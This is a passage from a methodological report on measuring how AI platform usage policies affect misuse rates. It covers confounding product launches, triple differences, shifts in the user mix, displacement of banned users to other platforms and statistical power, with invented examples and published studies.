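The estimates are less precise when the policy and launch dates are closer together. Let q be the share of the variation in the policy indicator that the launch indicator explains, after allowing for the group and period constants. Controlling for the launch multiplies the variance of the policy estimate by 1 / (1 − q). The next table assumes one treated group, a comparison group with neither change, and ten weeks of daily records on each side of the policy date.

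| The treated group gets the model | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the policy | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| 3 days earlier | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 week earlier | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 weeks earlier | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 weeks earlier | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 8 weeks earlier | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume both effects appear immediately and stay constant, and that random fluctuations on different days are unrelated. If users need two weeks to explore a new model, a launch one week before the policy takes effect will still be changing their behaviour when it does.

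Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, simulated what happens when researchers do and don't control for a second policy. They took opioid death rates in the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016 and assigned two imaginary policies to 5 or 30 of the states. They then changed the death rates by known amounts and tested whether regressions could recover the effects. When the policies started less than a year or so apart, regressions that left one out overstated the other's effect by 82% if they controlled for the previous year's deaths and by 90% if they used two-way fixed effects.

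Including both policies almost eliminated the bias, to under 2% in the model with past deaths, but the estimates were less precise when the policies' dates were close. When the policy under study always came first, the bias returned, and the regression overestimated that policy's effect by 11% to 23% because it attributed part of the later policy's effect to the earlier one. Griffin and colleagues explain that a fixed order gives the regression less information, since no state has the later policy without the earlier one. A developer that always releases the model first and updates the rules afterwards would create the same problem. Adding states that had only one of the two policies made the estimates more accurate and more precise.

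These results are encouraging for analysts who control for a launch, but the simulations assumed that each policy had the same effect in every state. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows that when effects vary, controlling for a launch can make the policy estimate worse. The policy's coefficient is then the sum of a weighted average of the policy's own effects, possibly with negative weights, and a weighted sum of the launch's effects, with weights that add up to zero. The second part disappears if the launch had the same effect in every group and week, but otherwise some of the launch's effect ends up in the policy estimate. In the paper's reanalysis of a study of daycare regulations, the largest possible bias was almost five times as large when the regression included both regulations as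 when it included only one.

The example above shows how this happens. Suppose the launch's effect in the model-first group grows from −2.0 in period 2 to −3.0 in period 3, so that this group's final rate is 7.0 instead of 8.0. Comparing it with the group that got neither change gives a policy effect of (7.0 − 9.5) − (10.0 − 10.5) = −2.0, twice the true one. A better comparison is a group that also got the model in period 2 but never got the policy. If the launch's effect grew equally there and misuse fell from 6.5 to 5.0, the estimate is correct:

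(7.0 − 9.5) − (5.0 − 6.5) = −1.0

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose an estimator that uses only groups in which one treatment changes while the others stay the same, and compares them with groups that previously had the same treatments and kept them all. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024) similarly uses groups that only the confounding event reached to estimate that event's effect on the treated groups. Both methods need suitable groups, which may be scarce. In the daycare data, only a few of the groups that changed their rules had a valid match.

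The *Multiple Events* method also assumes that the two effects are additive. *Strengthening tobacco control research* points out that policies introduced together may change each other's effects, and that the evidence on this in tobacco control is limited and mixed. On an AI platform, a new model may refuse many of the requests that a new rule forbids, so the rule has less misuse left to prevent. The policy might lower completed misuse by 1.0 with the old model but by only 0.4 with the new one. For a developer that will keep the new model, 0.4 is the more useful figure.

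The cleanest design is to release the model to everyone on the same day and then introduce the policy to randomly formed groups of accounts on different dates. The launch would then affect all groups about equally.

### Using another kind of misuse as a further comparison

Sometimes the regions that come under a policy also get the new model first. An analyst may then be able to estimate the launch's effect from a kind of misuse that the policy does not address, a design called a triple difference. In the following example, a policy against fraud and a new model both reach some regions but not others, and the policy does not mention harassment.

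| Change in misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Where the policy applies | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (targeted) | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Harassment (untargeted) | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Triple difference | | | −1.5 |

An ordinary difference-in-differences for fraud gives −2.5, which includes the effect of the launch. Harassment, which the policy did not address, fell by an extra 1.0 in the same regions. If the launch lowered fraud by the same amount, the policy's effect on fraud is −2.5 − (−1.0) = −1.5.

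The result depends on two assumptions, which the following formula makes explicit:

Triple difference = (policy's effect on fraud − policy's effect on harassment) + (launch's effect on fraud − launch's effect on harassment)

The estimate is correct if the launch affected both kinds of misuse equally and the policy had no effect on harassment. Neither is certain.

Refusal training gives good reason to doubt that the launch affected fraud and harassment equally. If the developer trained the new model to refuse phishing emails, the launch could have lowered completed fraud by 2.5 and harassment by 1.0, in which case the policy had no effect. If the training concentrated on harassment instead, the launch may have lowered fraud by only 0.2, which would make the policy's effect −2.3. The safeguards that came with Claude Fable 5.2 concerned cybersecurity and biology, so malware would be a poor comparison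 for most other kinds of misuse around that launch. Counting attempts instead of completed misuse reduces the problem, though users who expect a refusal may stop asking.

A new detector for a single category has a similar effect. Suppose the true fraud rate in the policy regions is 6.0 after the policy starts, and a new fraud detector there finds 95% of cases instead of 80%. The new detector adds 0.9 to the recorded rate, which would hide more than half of a policy effect of −1.5.

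A launch that lowers every misuse rate by the same percentage can still bias the triple difference. If fraud started at 10.0 and harassment at 4.0, a 20% reduction lowers fraud by 2.0 and harassment by 0.8, which alone produces a triple difference of −1.2. An influx of harmless conversations has this effect because both rates are divided by the total number of conversations. The analyst can avoid the problem by studying the ratio of fraud to harassment violations, since that total cancels out.

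A developer can test the assumption about the launch before relying on it. It could send the same stored requests to the old and new models and compare how much refusals rose for each kind of misuse. It could also check whether fraud and harassment moved together after earlier launches that came without a policy change. If they did, they are more likely to have moved together after the latest one, unless the new model had new safeguards for one of them.

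The policy may also affect harassment, which it doesn't target, for instance if some of the people banned for fraud were also harassing others. Suppose the launch lowered fraud and harassment by 0.5 each, while the policy lowered fraud by 2.0 and harassment by 0.5. These effects fit the table just as well, but the triple difference of −1.5 would then understate the policy's effect on fraud by a quarter.

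### A moderation rule for Google's app store

McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, used a triple difference to study a rule change on social media, with data on 28 million posts by 62,000 users. On 27 July 2022, Google tightened its rules for apps in its Play Store, expanding the section on sensitive events, such as civil unrest and public health emergencies, and restating the ban on threatening content. Three similar social networks with mostly conservative users had different incentives to comply. Gettr was already in the store, Truth Social wanted to get in, and Gab had been excluded since 2017.

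The study compares posts before and after the rule, Gettr and Truth Social with Gab, and users who had posted more threatening content with those who had posted less. The last comparison uses kinds of user where the fraud example used kinds of misuse. A Google program scored how threatening each post was on a scale from 0 to 1. McRae estimated how much more these scores fell for a user one standard deviation above the average in earlier threats than for an average user, and how much larger this extra fall was than on Gab. The difference from Gab was 44% of the average earlier score on Gettr and 26% on Truth Social, or 32% for the two together.

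McRae ran a long series of checks:

| Possible problem | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| More and less threatening users were already on different trends | Monthly estimates before the rule | No significant difference from Gab |
| American news, such as the FBI search of Donald Trump's home on 8 August | 14,639 Brazilian users of Gettr | Nearly the same drop |
| Later events, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October | Search for other breaks in the series | No comparable break |
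| Threatening users left | Separate estimates for users who stayed and users who left | Similar effects |
| The networks had different kinds of users | Samples with matching earlier threat scores | Similar effects |
| The rule also changed behaviour on Gab | 2,555 people active on both Gettr and Gab | No detectable difference from other Gab users |

Together, these checks make it unlikely that a news event or a change in who used the networks caused the fall. Users are also unlikely to have reacted to Google's announcement, because McRae found no media coverage of the change. The study measured posts that were still visible online, so it can't fully separate the networks' removal of posts from users' own restraint. It estimates the total effect of Google's pressure, including both.

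Regression to the mean is a more serious concern. The study ranked users by their average score before the rule, so the scores of users who ranked high partly by chance would fall from 27 July, when the ranking period ended, even without a rule. Comparing them with Gab users removes this effect only if chance influenced the rankings equally on Gab. But the regressions used about 114 records per user on Gettr, 848 on Truth Social and 1,791 on Gab. Averages based on fewer posts are noisier, so scores should fall most on Gettr and least on Gab, which is also the order of the estimated effects. The Brazilian sample can't rule out this explanation, since the same ranking method would produce the same drop there.

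Some evidence suggests that the rule had a real effect. Scores among the most threatening users kept falling until about the end of September, whereas a purely statistical drop would have been immediate. Among people who left Gettr in the three months after the rule, the most threatening users were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely than the least threatening to have complained about or discussed moderation beforehand. Google also rejected Truth Social's app in August because of its weak moderation and accepted it in October. The networks therefore probably moderated more, but the 44% estimate for Gettr may be too high. Ranking users by their posts from one period and measuring their starting level in a later one would show how much of the drop remains.

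A developer that divides accounts into frequent and occasional misusers would face the same problem, because most accounts have only a few conversations to rank them by.

### Outcomes and dates that should show no effect

A negative-control outcome is one that the policy can't plausibly affect but that a suspected concurrent change would. An analyst looking for a detector upgrade that reached only the treated group could count how often the detector flags conversations that reviewers have confirmed to be harmless. If these false flags rise by 0.8 per 10,000 relative to the comparison group, the detector or the mix of topics has changed, and the misuse estimate is suspect.

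A triple difference would subtract that change from the estimate, whereas a negative control only serves as a warning. The negative control requires weaker assumptions, because the analyst need not assume that the concurrent change affected both outcomes equally. But the control has to respond to the suspected change. The number of cooking questions, for example, would reveal a surge of new users but not a model that refuses more requests for malware. An analyst who tries twenty unrelated controls should expect about one to show a statistically significant change by chance.

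McRae's Brazilian sample is a variation on this idea. The Brazilian users came under the same moderation as the Americans but had little reason to react to American politics. For a model launch, the corresponding test would use a group that got the policy but not the new model. If misuse fell in that group as well, the launch can't be the whole explanation.

A placebo date is a date that the analyst treats as the start of a policy even though no policy started then, so any estimated effect must come from something else. Analysts often choose quiet weeks, which show how much the groups normally diverge but not the effect of a launch. If the policy coincided with a launch, earlier launches that came without new rules are better placebo dates.

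Suppose three earlier launches, each of which also reached the treated group first, gave estimates of −0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, and the launch that came with the policy gave −1.0. If the latest launch's own effect was within the range of the earlier ones, the policy's effect was between −0.1 and −0.7, which is smaller than the raw estimate of −1.0. This range would be misleading if the latest model's safeguards were much stricter than those of earlier models.

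### A rise in attacks from outside the platform

Misuse can also change because of events unrelated to the developer. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

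The rise began before Anthropic announced its new policy in October and continued after the rules took effect in November. It may have hidden a real reduction in cyber misuse, because a before-and-after comparison would show only the net change.

A comparison group removes an outside rise in cyber misuse only if the rise affects both groups equally. Attackers who automate their work probably prefer the API to a chat app. Suppose the outside trend raises cyber misuse by 2.0 per 10,000 in the API and by 0.5 in the app. If a policy with no effect starts in the app first, difference-in-differences gives 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5, which wrongly suggests that the policy reduced misuse. If it starts in the API first, the estimate is +1.5. A triple difference that uses romance scams as the misuse the policy doesn't target would not help, because the rise in hacking leaves romance scams largely unchanged.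 Comparing randomly chosen groups of API customers would be much safer, because attackers would be about equally common in each group.

The effect on a particular developer's records could still be small. Attacks that use open models on the attackers' own computers never appear in those records. Resold access does appear, but as activity by the accounts that resell it. The national figures are therefore a reason to look for a rise in the records, but they don't show how much to subtract.

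### When the users change

The misuse rate can rise or fall even if no user changes their behaviour. Suppose newcomers misuse the app in 20 of every 10,000 conversations and established users in 2. A popular launch then raises the newcomers' share of conversations from 10% to 30%:

Before: 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.8
After: 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 2 = 7.4

The overall rate nearly doubles. If the comparison group's mix of users stays the same, the difference-in-differences estimate of the policy's effect includes the whole increase of 3.6.

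Reweighting is one remedy. The analyst calculates the misuse rate separately for newcomers and established users, and then combines the rates using the same shares in both periods. Suppose the policy lowered the newcomers' rate from 20 to 15 in the same weeks:

| Misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shares in each period | 3.8 | 5.9 | +2.1 |
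| 10% newcomers in both periods | 3.8 | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| 30% newcomers in both periods | 7.4 | 5.9 | −1.5 |

With the actual shares, a policy that reduced misuse appears to have increased it. The 10% and 30% rows both show a reduction, but it is three times as large in the 30% row, where newcomers make up more of the population. Both estimates are correct, the first for the platform before the launch and the second for the platform the developer now manages.

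Reweighting to hold the mix of users fixed is appropriate when the product launch changed that mix. If the policy itself discouraged some newcomers from joining, their smaller share is part of the policy's effect, and reweighting would remove that part from the estimate.

Another remedy is to follow a fixed cohort, such as all accounts that existed before the announcement, so that people who join because of the launch can't affect the result. But after a few months, all of the cohort's newcomers will have become established users or left. If those who stay behave like other established users, the cohort's rate falls from 3.8 to 2.0 even without the policy. The analyst should therefore compare the cohort with accounts of the same age in the comparison group, or compare accounts whose first month fell before the policy with accounts whose first month fell after it. Bans also change who remains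 in a cohort.

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how much the mix of users can matter in real platform data. The paper is about employment rather than misuse, and it draws on published data about what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot, which economists use to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. People in computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but they hold only 3.4% of American jobs.

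Yin and Ogut ran the same regression of employment on AI exposure with ten versions of the platform data. The estimated decline in employment was 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data from Claude's consumer app and 0.22 with the latest. Between the earliest and latest data, Anthropic launched the programming tool Claude Code and changed its prices at least twice. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the estimate. When they reweighted the conversations to match the occupations of the American workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot.

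The platform's own users are the right population for measuring misuse, so they don't need to match the workforce. But the study shows that launches and prices can change who uses a platform enough to alter a statistical result. It also shows that having a large number of conversations does not prevent this. More data from the same users makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes only those users.

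Reweighting can only correct for differences that the platform records. Yin and Ogut could adjust for the share of programmers, but not for the possibility that programmers who use Claude do different work from those who don't. Similarly, if a cheaper model attracts newcomers who misuse it in 30 of every 10,000 conversations, compared with 20 for earlier newcomers, the newcomers' rate rises although no individual has changed. Holding the share of newcomers fixed doesn't correct for this. Dividing newcomers further by country, payment method or how they found the app may help, but leaves fewer violations in each category.

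## Users who leave, return or move elsewhere

A usage policy, like a product launch, can change who uses a platform. When a company bans people for misuse, some of them stop, some open new accounts, and some continue on another product. If that product is the comparison group, the difference-in-differences estimate will be wrong even if trends would have been parallel without the policy.

### When misuse moves into the comparison group

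Difference-in-differences assumes that a policy in one group doesn't change misuse in the others, an assumption economists call no interference. Suppose two products of equal size each have a misuse rate of 10.0 per 10,000 conversations. A policy starts in one, and misuse equal to 1.0 per 10,000 conversations moves to the other.

| Misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
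|---|---|---|---|
| Covered product | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| Uncovered product | 10.0 | 11.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2.0 |
| Both products together | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The estimate is twice the actual fall in the covered product's violation rate, and total misuse has not changed. If the uncovered product had ten times as many conversations, the same violations would raise its rate by only 0.1. The estimate would then be −1.1, which is close to the actual change in the covered product but would still not measure the change in total misuse.

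Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, gives the general formula:

DiD = effect on the covered group − spillover onto the comparison group

The estimated effect is the true effect minus the spillover into the comparison group, here −1.0 − (+1.0) = −2.0. Spillovers can also be negative. If a fraud ring works in both products and gives up after the company bans its accounts in one, misuse falls in the comparison group too. With a spillover of −0.4, a true effect of −1.0 would be estimated as −0.6.

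In a staggered rollout, displacement makes the policy's effect appear to keep growing. Suppose four groups are equal in size, each group's misuse rate falls to 9.0 once the policy covers it, and the displaced misuse spreads evenly over the groups still uncovered.

| Groups covered (invented figures) | Rate in covered groups | Rate in uncovered groups | Estimate for the first group | Average of all four |
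|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.0 | | 10.0 |
| One | 9.0 | 10.3 | −1.3 | 10.0 |
| Two | 9.0 | 11.0 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| Three | 9.0 | 13.0 | −4.0 | 10.0 |

The last group's starting level is also misleading, because its 13.0 includes misuse from the other three groups. If its rate falls to 9.0 when the policy arrives, misuse seems to have dropped by 4.0, but the rate is only 1.0 below its original 10.0. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, handles this by taking the baseline from a period before any group was affected and splitting the effect in two. The switching effect is how much the last group's rate changes when the policy covers it while the other three stay covered (9.0 − 13.0 = −4.0). The spillover effect is how much its rate changes when the policy covers the other three while it is still uncovered (13.0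 − 10.0 = +3.0). The two add up to the total effect of −1.0.

### Three effects of one policy

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 conversations a week, including 1,200 violations. Of the violations, 400 come from accounts that the company bans when the policy starts. The people behind those accounts then commit 150 violations a week through new accounts in the same app and 150 on another company's model, and the other 100 violations stop. Nobody else changes their behaviour.

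| Violations per 10,000 of the app's conversations (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users who were never banned | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| By everyone in the app | 12.0 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| By the same people, in the app or elsewhere | 12.0 | 11.0 | −1.0 |

The first row shows that the new rules did not make the app's remaining users more careful. The app's misuse rate still fell by a fifth, because the bans removed some of the heaviest misusers. The third row is closest to what the public cares about, but the developer can't calculate it from its own records.

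An analyst who followed only accounts that existed before the policy would find a fall from 12.0 to 8.0, because the people who came back are using new accounts. They look like newcomers in the records, so the analyst could easily blame a recent product launch for attracting users more prone to misuse.

Organised misusers return after being banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that resell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic had banned 20,000 of its accounts every week for half a year and the network had replaced them each time, that network alone would have produced 520,000 bans, nearly 5% of the 11.4 million Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish how many different people the 11.4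 million bans affected.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts behind a covert influence operation from Russia. A 2025 report with the same title describes another round of bans against the same operation, which had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Cases like these show that return and displacement happen, but not how often.

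### Who left Reddit after the Great Ban

Reddit's Great Ban provides better data on who leaves and who stays. The site closed about 2,000 communities for hate speech and other abuse in June 2020. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) followed 16,540 people who had regularly commented in 15 of the most popular banned communities. The comparison group was 16,937 users of three large general communities who had not posted in the banned ones. A classifier scored the toxicity of both groups' comments over the seven months before and after the ban. Nobody could post in the closed communities afterwards, so the before-and-after comparison used only comments elsewhere on Reddit.

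| Average toxicity score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users of banned communities who left Reddit | 0.167 | |
| Users of banned communities who stayed | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| Comparison users who stayed | 0.120 | 0.119 |

After the ban, 15.6% of users of the banned communities stopped commenting, compared with 1.8% of users in the comparison group. Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Average toxicity was 0.150 among everyone active before the ban and 0.009 lower among everyone active after it. About a third of this drop came from the departures alone. Among the users who stayed, Cima and colleagues estimate that the ban lowered toxicity by 0.006, or 4.1%.

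That small average combines opposite reactions. Toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, roughly 70% of the average score, for about 5% of those who stayed. The pattern persisted among users who commented a lot in both periods, whose scores are less likely to swing widely by chance, and very large changes were much rarer in the comparison group. Most of the users whose toxicity rose sharply did not become more active, which limited the harm. A developer could see something similar if a new rule made most users slightly more careful and provoked a few into testing its limits.

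The study assumes no interference because the two groups had no users in common, but people from the banned communities could still argue with comparison users elsewhere on Reddit. The comparison group's score hardly moved, so any such effect was probably small.

It is less clear what happened to the people who left. Cima and colleagues presume that many moved to other platforms, but had no data from those platforms. They also tracked users by account ID, so anyone who came back to Reddit with a new account counts as having left.

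### What turned up on other sites

Studies of the receiving platforms find that displacement varies widely. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) estimates how many people abandoned Reddit for Voat, a similar site with looser rules, after earlier bans. Only 4% of the users of FatPeopleHate, a community for mocking fat people, moved completely (roughly 2,800 people), compared with 20% of the users of GreatAwakening, a conspiracy community (roughly 4,900). The difference suggests that displacement depends on how much people care about what they have lost. A professional scammer may therefore be more likely to move than someone who tried a forbidden request out of curiosity.

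Displacement can also be temporary. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that went offline repeatedly after internet companies withdrew their services. Its users quickly moved to Telegram but went back when the forum came back online. A rival forum showed no significant change. Measuring Telegram activity only in the first weeks would have overestimated the lasting displacement.

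Banned files, like users, can move to other platforms. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models designed to imitate real people, which people had often used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper efforts to make such images, at least temporarily. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger platform for AI models.

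About one in ten of the models deleted from Civitai had reappeared on Hugging Face. An analyst who used Hugging Face as the comparison group would subtract a rise of 5,000 from a fall of 50,000 and report a reduction of 55,000, although the two sites together had lost only 45,000. The true reduction in availability was even smaller, because users had also kept private copies. They began saving models after Civitai signalled that its rules would change, and the company gave uploaders a short period before removal. A notice period gives people time to move their material as well as to learn the rules.

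The re-uploaded models had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for celebrities' names would have found almost nothing. The reporter could identify them only because the Zurich researchers had kept a record of every deleted file. File counts also don't show how many people used the models, and a few popular models may matter more than thousands of obscure ones.

The study of deepfake sites by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measures activity instead. After the US House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepFakes closed, activity rose on all three of the sites they examined:

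| Section studied | Additional posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First site, deepfakes | 737 | 0.037 |
| Second site, "AI-generated" label | 103 | 0.020 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 0.100 |

The figure for 4chan is the least certain. An outage took the whole site offline for eleven days and ended just before the vote, which makes the forecast of normal activity less reliable. Posts on that board are also requests rather than images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. On the second site, posts labelled "Celebrities" fell by 65 a week relative to the forecast. That fall was not statistically significant, and some users may have just changed labels.

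Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity from one site to another, but their figures suggest that movement from MrDeepFakes can't explain all of the increase. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of about 134 a week. The first site alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier by the end, or its users posted much more after they moved, most of the increase must have come from somewhere else. Publicity about the law may have attracted new people, or deepfakes may have been growing faster than other pornography anyway. The study is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence about where the increase came from, because it did not follow individual users.

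MrDeepFakes itself grew out of a ban on another platform. After Reddit banned its main deepfake community in February 2018, many of the members moved to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

### Recognising people who come back

A platform can count people instead of accounts if it can tell which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) used 8,551 pairs of banned Wikipedia accounts and their successors to train a program that matches them. The program ranks the possible predecessors of a new account, and it scored 0.97 out of 1, which means the right one was nearly always first. But someone had already identified those pairs, so the data leave out people who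 hid their return successfully, and the program would presumably do worse on them.

Linking accounts to the same user must also work equally well before and after the policy. If the company improves its linking when the policy starts, it will detect more returning users, and the bans will seem to have become less effective. Links can be wrong too, since colleagues or family members may share a payment card.

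Where linking is unreliable, the analyst can divide violations by when the account was opened. In the example, the app's rate of 9.5 after the policy would split into 8.0 from accounts opened before the announcement and 1.5 from later ones. The 1.5 would include violations by genuine newcomers as well as returning users. The analyst can estimate the newcomers' share from accounts of the same age in the comparison group, provided banned users didn't move there too. A sudden rise in misuse by new accounts in the days after a wave of bans would be a fairly strong sign that banned users were returning, but it wouldn't show which accounts were theirs.

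*Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) provides a formal test for whether the mix of people observed has changed. The test compares an estimate that assumes a stable mix with one that doesn't. A large gap between the two suggests that the population has changed, but it can't show whether the missing people stopped, came back or moved elsewhere.

### Keeping a buffer between groups

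The analyst can keep displaced misuse out of the comparison by excluding the groups most likely to receive it. Butts shows that this recovers the effect on the covered group if spillovers reach only nearby groups and the more distant groups would have followed the same trend as the covered group without the policy. On a platform, two products can count as "near" if many accounts used both before the announcement.

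Suppose misuse falls by 1.0 in the covered app, rises by 1.0 in a second app that many of the same people use, and stays the same in a third product with few users in common. Using the average of the two uncovered products as the comparison gives an estimated effect of −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5, while using only the third gives the correct −1.0. Comparing the second with the third gives the displacement, +1.0. If the covered app and the second app are equally large, the policy has moved misuse without reducing the total.

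One study compared American Empowerment Zones, poor areas where businesses received tax and other incentives, with rejected applicants that were mostly far away, and found that poverty fell in the zones. Another compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Butts points out that benefits spilling over the boundary could explain both results. The drawback of a buffer is that distant areas may also differ in other ways. A product with no users in common with the app probably attracts different people, whose misuse may follow a different trend. Leaving groups out also makes the estimate less precise.

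Assigning accounts to groups at random doesn't prevent interference, because one person can have accounts in both groups. Suppose a policy covers half of an app's accounts and bans remove 2.0 per 10,000 of the misuse in that half. Every banned user then resumes the same misuse through a new account, which the company assigns to one of the halves at random. Misuse falls by 1.0 in the covered half and rises by 1.0 in the other, so the estimate is −2.0 even though total misuse is unchanged. The company can assign linked accounts to the same half, but it will miss some links.

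A better design also varies the share of accounts the policy covers in each region, such as half in some randomly chosen regions and none in others. Comparing uncovered accounts between the two kinds of region shows how much misuse moved from covered to uncovered accounts, as long as people rarely switch regions. This comparison still can't detect misuse that left the platform.

### Measuring misuse elsewhere

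A developer can try to measure misuse in the places where it is likely to move, but it should choose those places before the policy starts so that it can't single out whichever site happened to grow. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology involved in AI-generated intimate images, from training data and models to search engines and payment processors. A developer could use this map to help choose where to look for that kind of misuse, though the map doesn't measure how much happens there.

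Following individuals between platforms usually requires them to keep the same username, which someone hiding from a fraud investigation is unlikely to do. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, includes people who moved from Reddit to Voat only if their usernames matched. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) used the same approach to find 454 people banned from Twitter who were active on Gettr, a rival network. They posted five times as much on Gettr as people who used both networks. This doesn't show that the bans made them more active, since they had only one of the two networks left. Counting what people say about moving can't replace tracking individuals. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) warns that discussion of bans and relocation on Voat doesn't show that identifiable users moved there.

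The alternative is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on any one platform. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, using influencers who were banned later as the comparison group. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were an estimated 63% lower (95% confidence interval: 46% to 75%) and views of their Wikipedia page 43% lower (24% to 57%). Even if the influencers moved to other platforms, they lost some of the public's attention. Part of the estimated drop could still come from interference, if fans turned to influencers in the comparison group who had not been banned yet. The result also may not carry over to AI misuse, because scammers, unlike influencers, don't risk losing an audience when they switch to another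 model.

For AI misuse, a comparable measure might be fraud reports to the police or complaints from victims. These include harm done with any model, but also harm done without AI, and many victims never report. One developer's policy would have to be very effective to show up in national figures.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer. The developer has no record of that use, so it has no conversations to classify or accounts to ban. Download counts show that someone obtained a model but not what they did with it, and one download can serve many people or none. Others can detect this kind of misuse only through its results, for instance when someone posts an image or a victim reports a scam.

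A developer should therefore report the effect on its product separately from any claim about misuse in general. In the example, the developer would know that 250 of the 400 violations had disappeared from the app, but not that 150 of those 250 continued elsewhere. It could report that the app's misuse rate fell by 2.5 per 10,000 and that the wider reduction was between 0 and 2.5. That range assumes that users who left do no more harm than before, but they might do more with a model that refuses less.

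## How certain an estimate can be with rare misuse and few groups

The examples so far have mostly treated recorded misuse rates as exact. Real rates fluctuate from week to week even when nothing important changes, so an analyst needs to know how large a fall could happen by chance. If a policy starts in one product and not in another, the analyst is comparing two products, which is a very small sample even if the records cover millions of conversations.

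### Why more conversations help so little

Suppose two products each have 1,000,000 conversations a week and a misuse rate of 10 per 10,000, so each has 1,000 violations a week. If violations are independent, a count of 1,000 typically varies by its square root, about 32, or 3.2%. The analyst averages four weeks before the policy and four weeks after it in both products. Each of the four averages comes from 4,000 violations and has a standard error of 1.6%, so the difference-in-differences estimate has a standard error of 3.2%. The analyst would almost certainly detect a true fall of 20%, which is more than six standard errors from zero.

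But misuse also fluctuates in ways that affect a whole product at once, for instance when a fraud ring arrives or schools close for the summer. In the model that Roth and colleagues describe, the error in a group's average has two parts:

error(g,t) = shock to the whole group + average of the individual errors

More conversations shrink only the individual part. If the shocks are typically 10% of the misuse rate, and are independent between products and from week to week, the standard error becomes:

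√[4 × (0.10² + 0.032²) / 4] = 10.5%

(One 4 is the number of averages and the other is the number of weeks in each.) A true fall of 20% is now 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the analyst has roughly an even chance of finding it statistically significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance, the true fall would have to be about 29%, or 2.8 standard errors. A hundred times as many conversations would lower the standard error only to 10.0%.

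An analyst who ignored the shocks would still use 3.2%. They would then report a significant effect about 55% of the time even if the policy had none.

Counting error matters more for rare kinds of misuse. At the rate of 0.2 per 10,000 that Anthropic reported for election violations, each product would have 20 violations a week. The standard error would be 22% from counting alone and 24% with the shocks, so more conversations would help a good deal. Some accounts also commit several violations, which increases counting error. If 300 accounts commit four violations each, the 1,200 violations are only as informative as 300 independent events, and the weekly counting error is 5.8% instead of 2.9%.

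Focusing on the people a policy could plausibly affect can help. Baker and colleagues point out that studies of Medicaid and mortality needed data linking deaths to income, because total deaths gave too little statistical power. Similarly, a rule for business customers who connect Claude to machinery would hardly show up in the misuse rate of all API traffic.

### Shocks that last for weeks

A fraud ring that arrives one week will probably still be there the next. The table below shows the standard error when shocks in neighbouring weeks are correlated and the correlation weakens as the weeks get further apart.

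| Weeks on each side of the start date | Independent shocks | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
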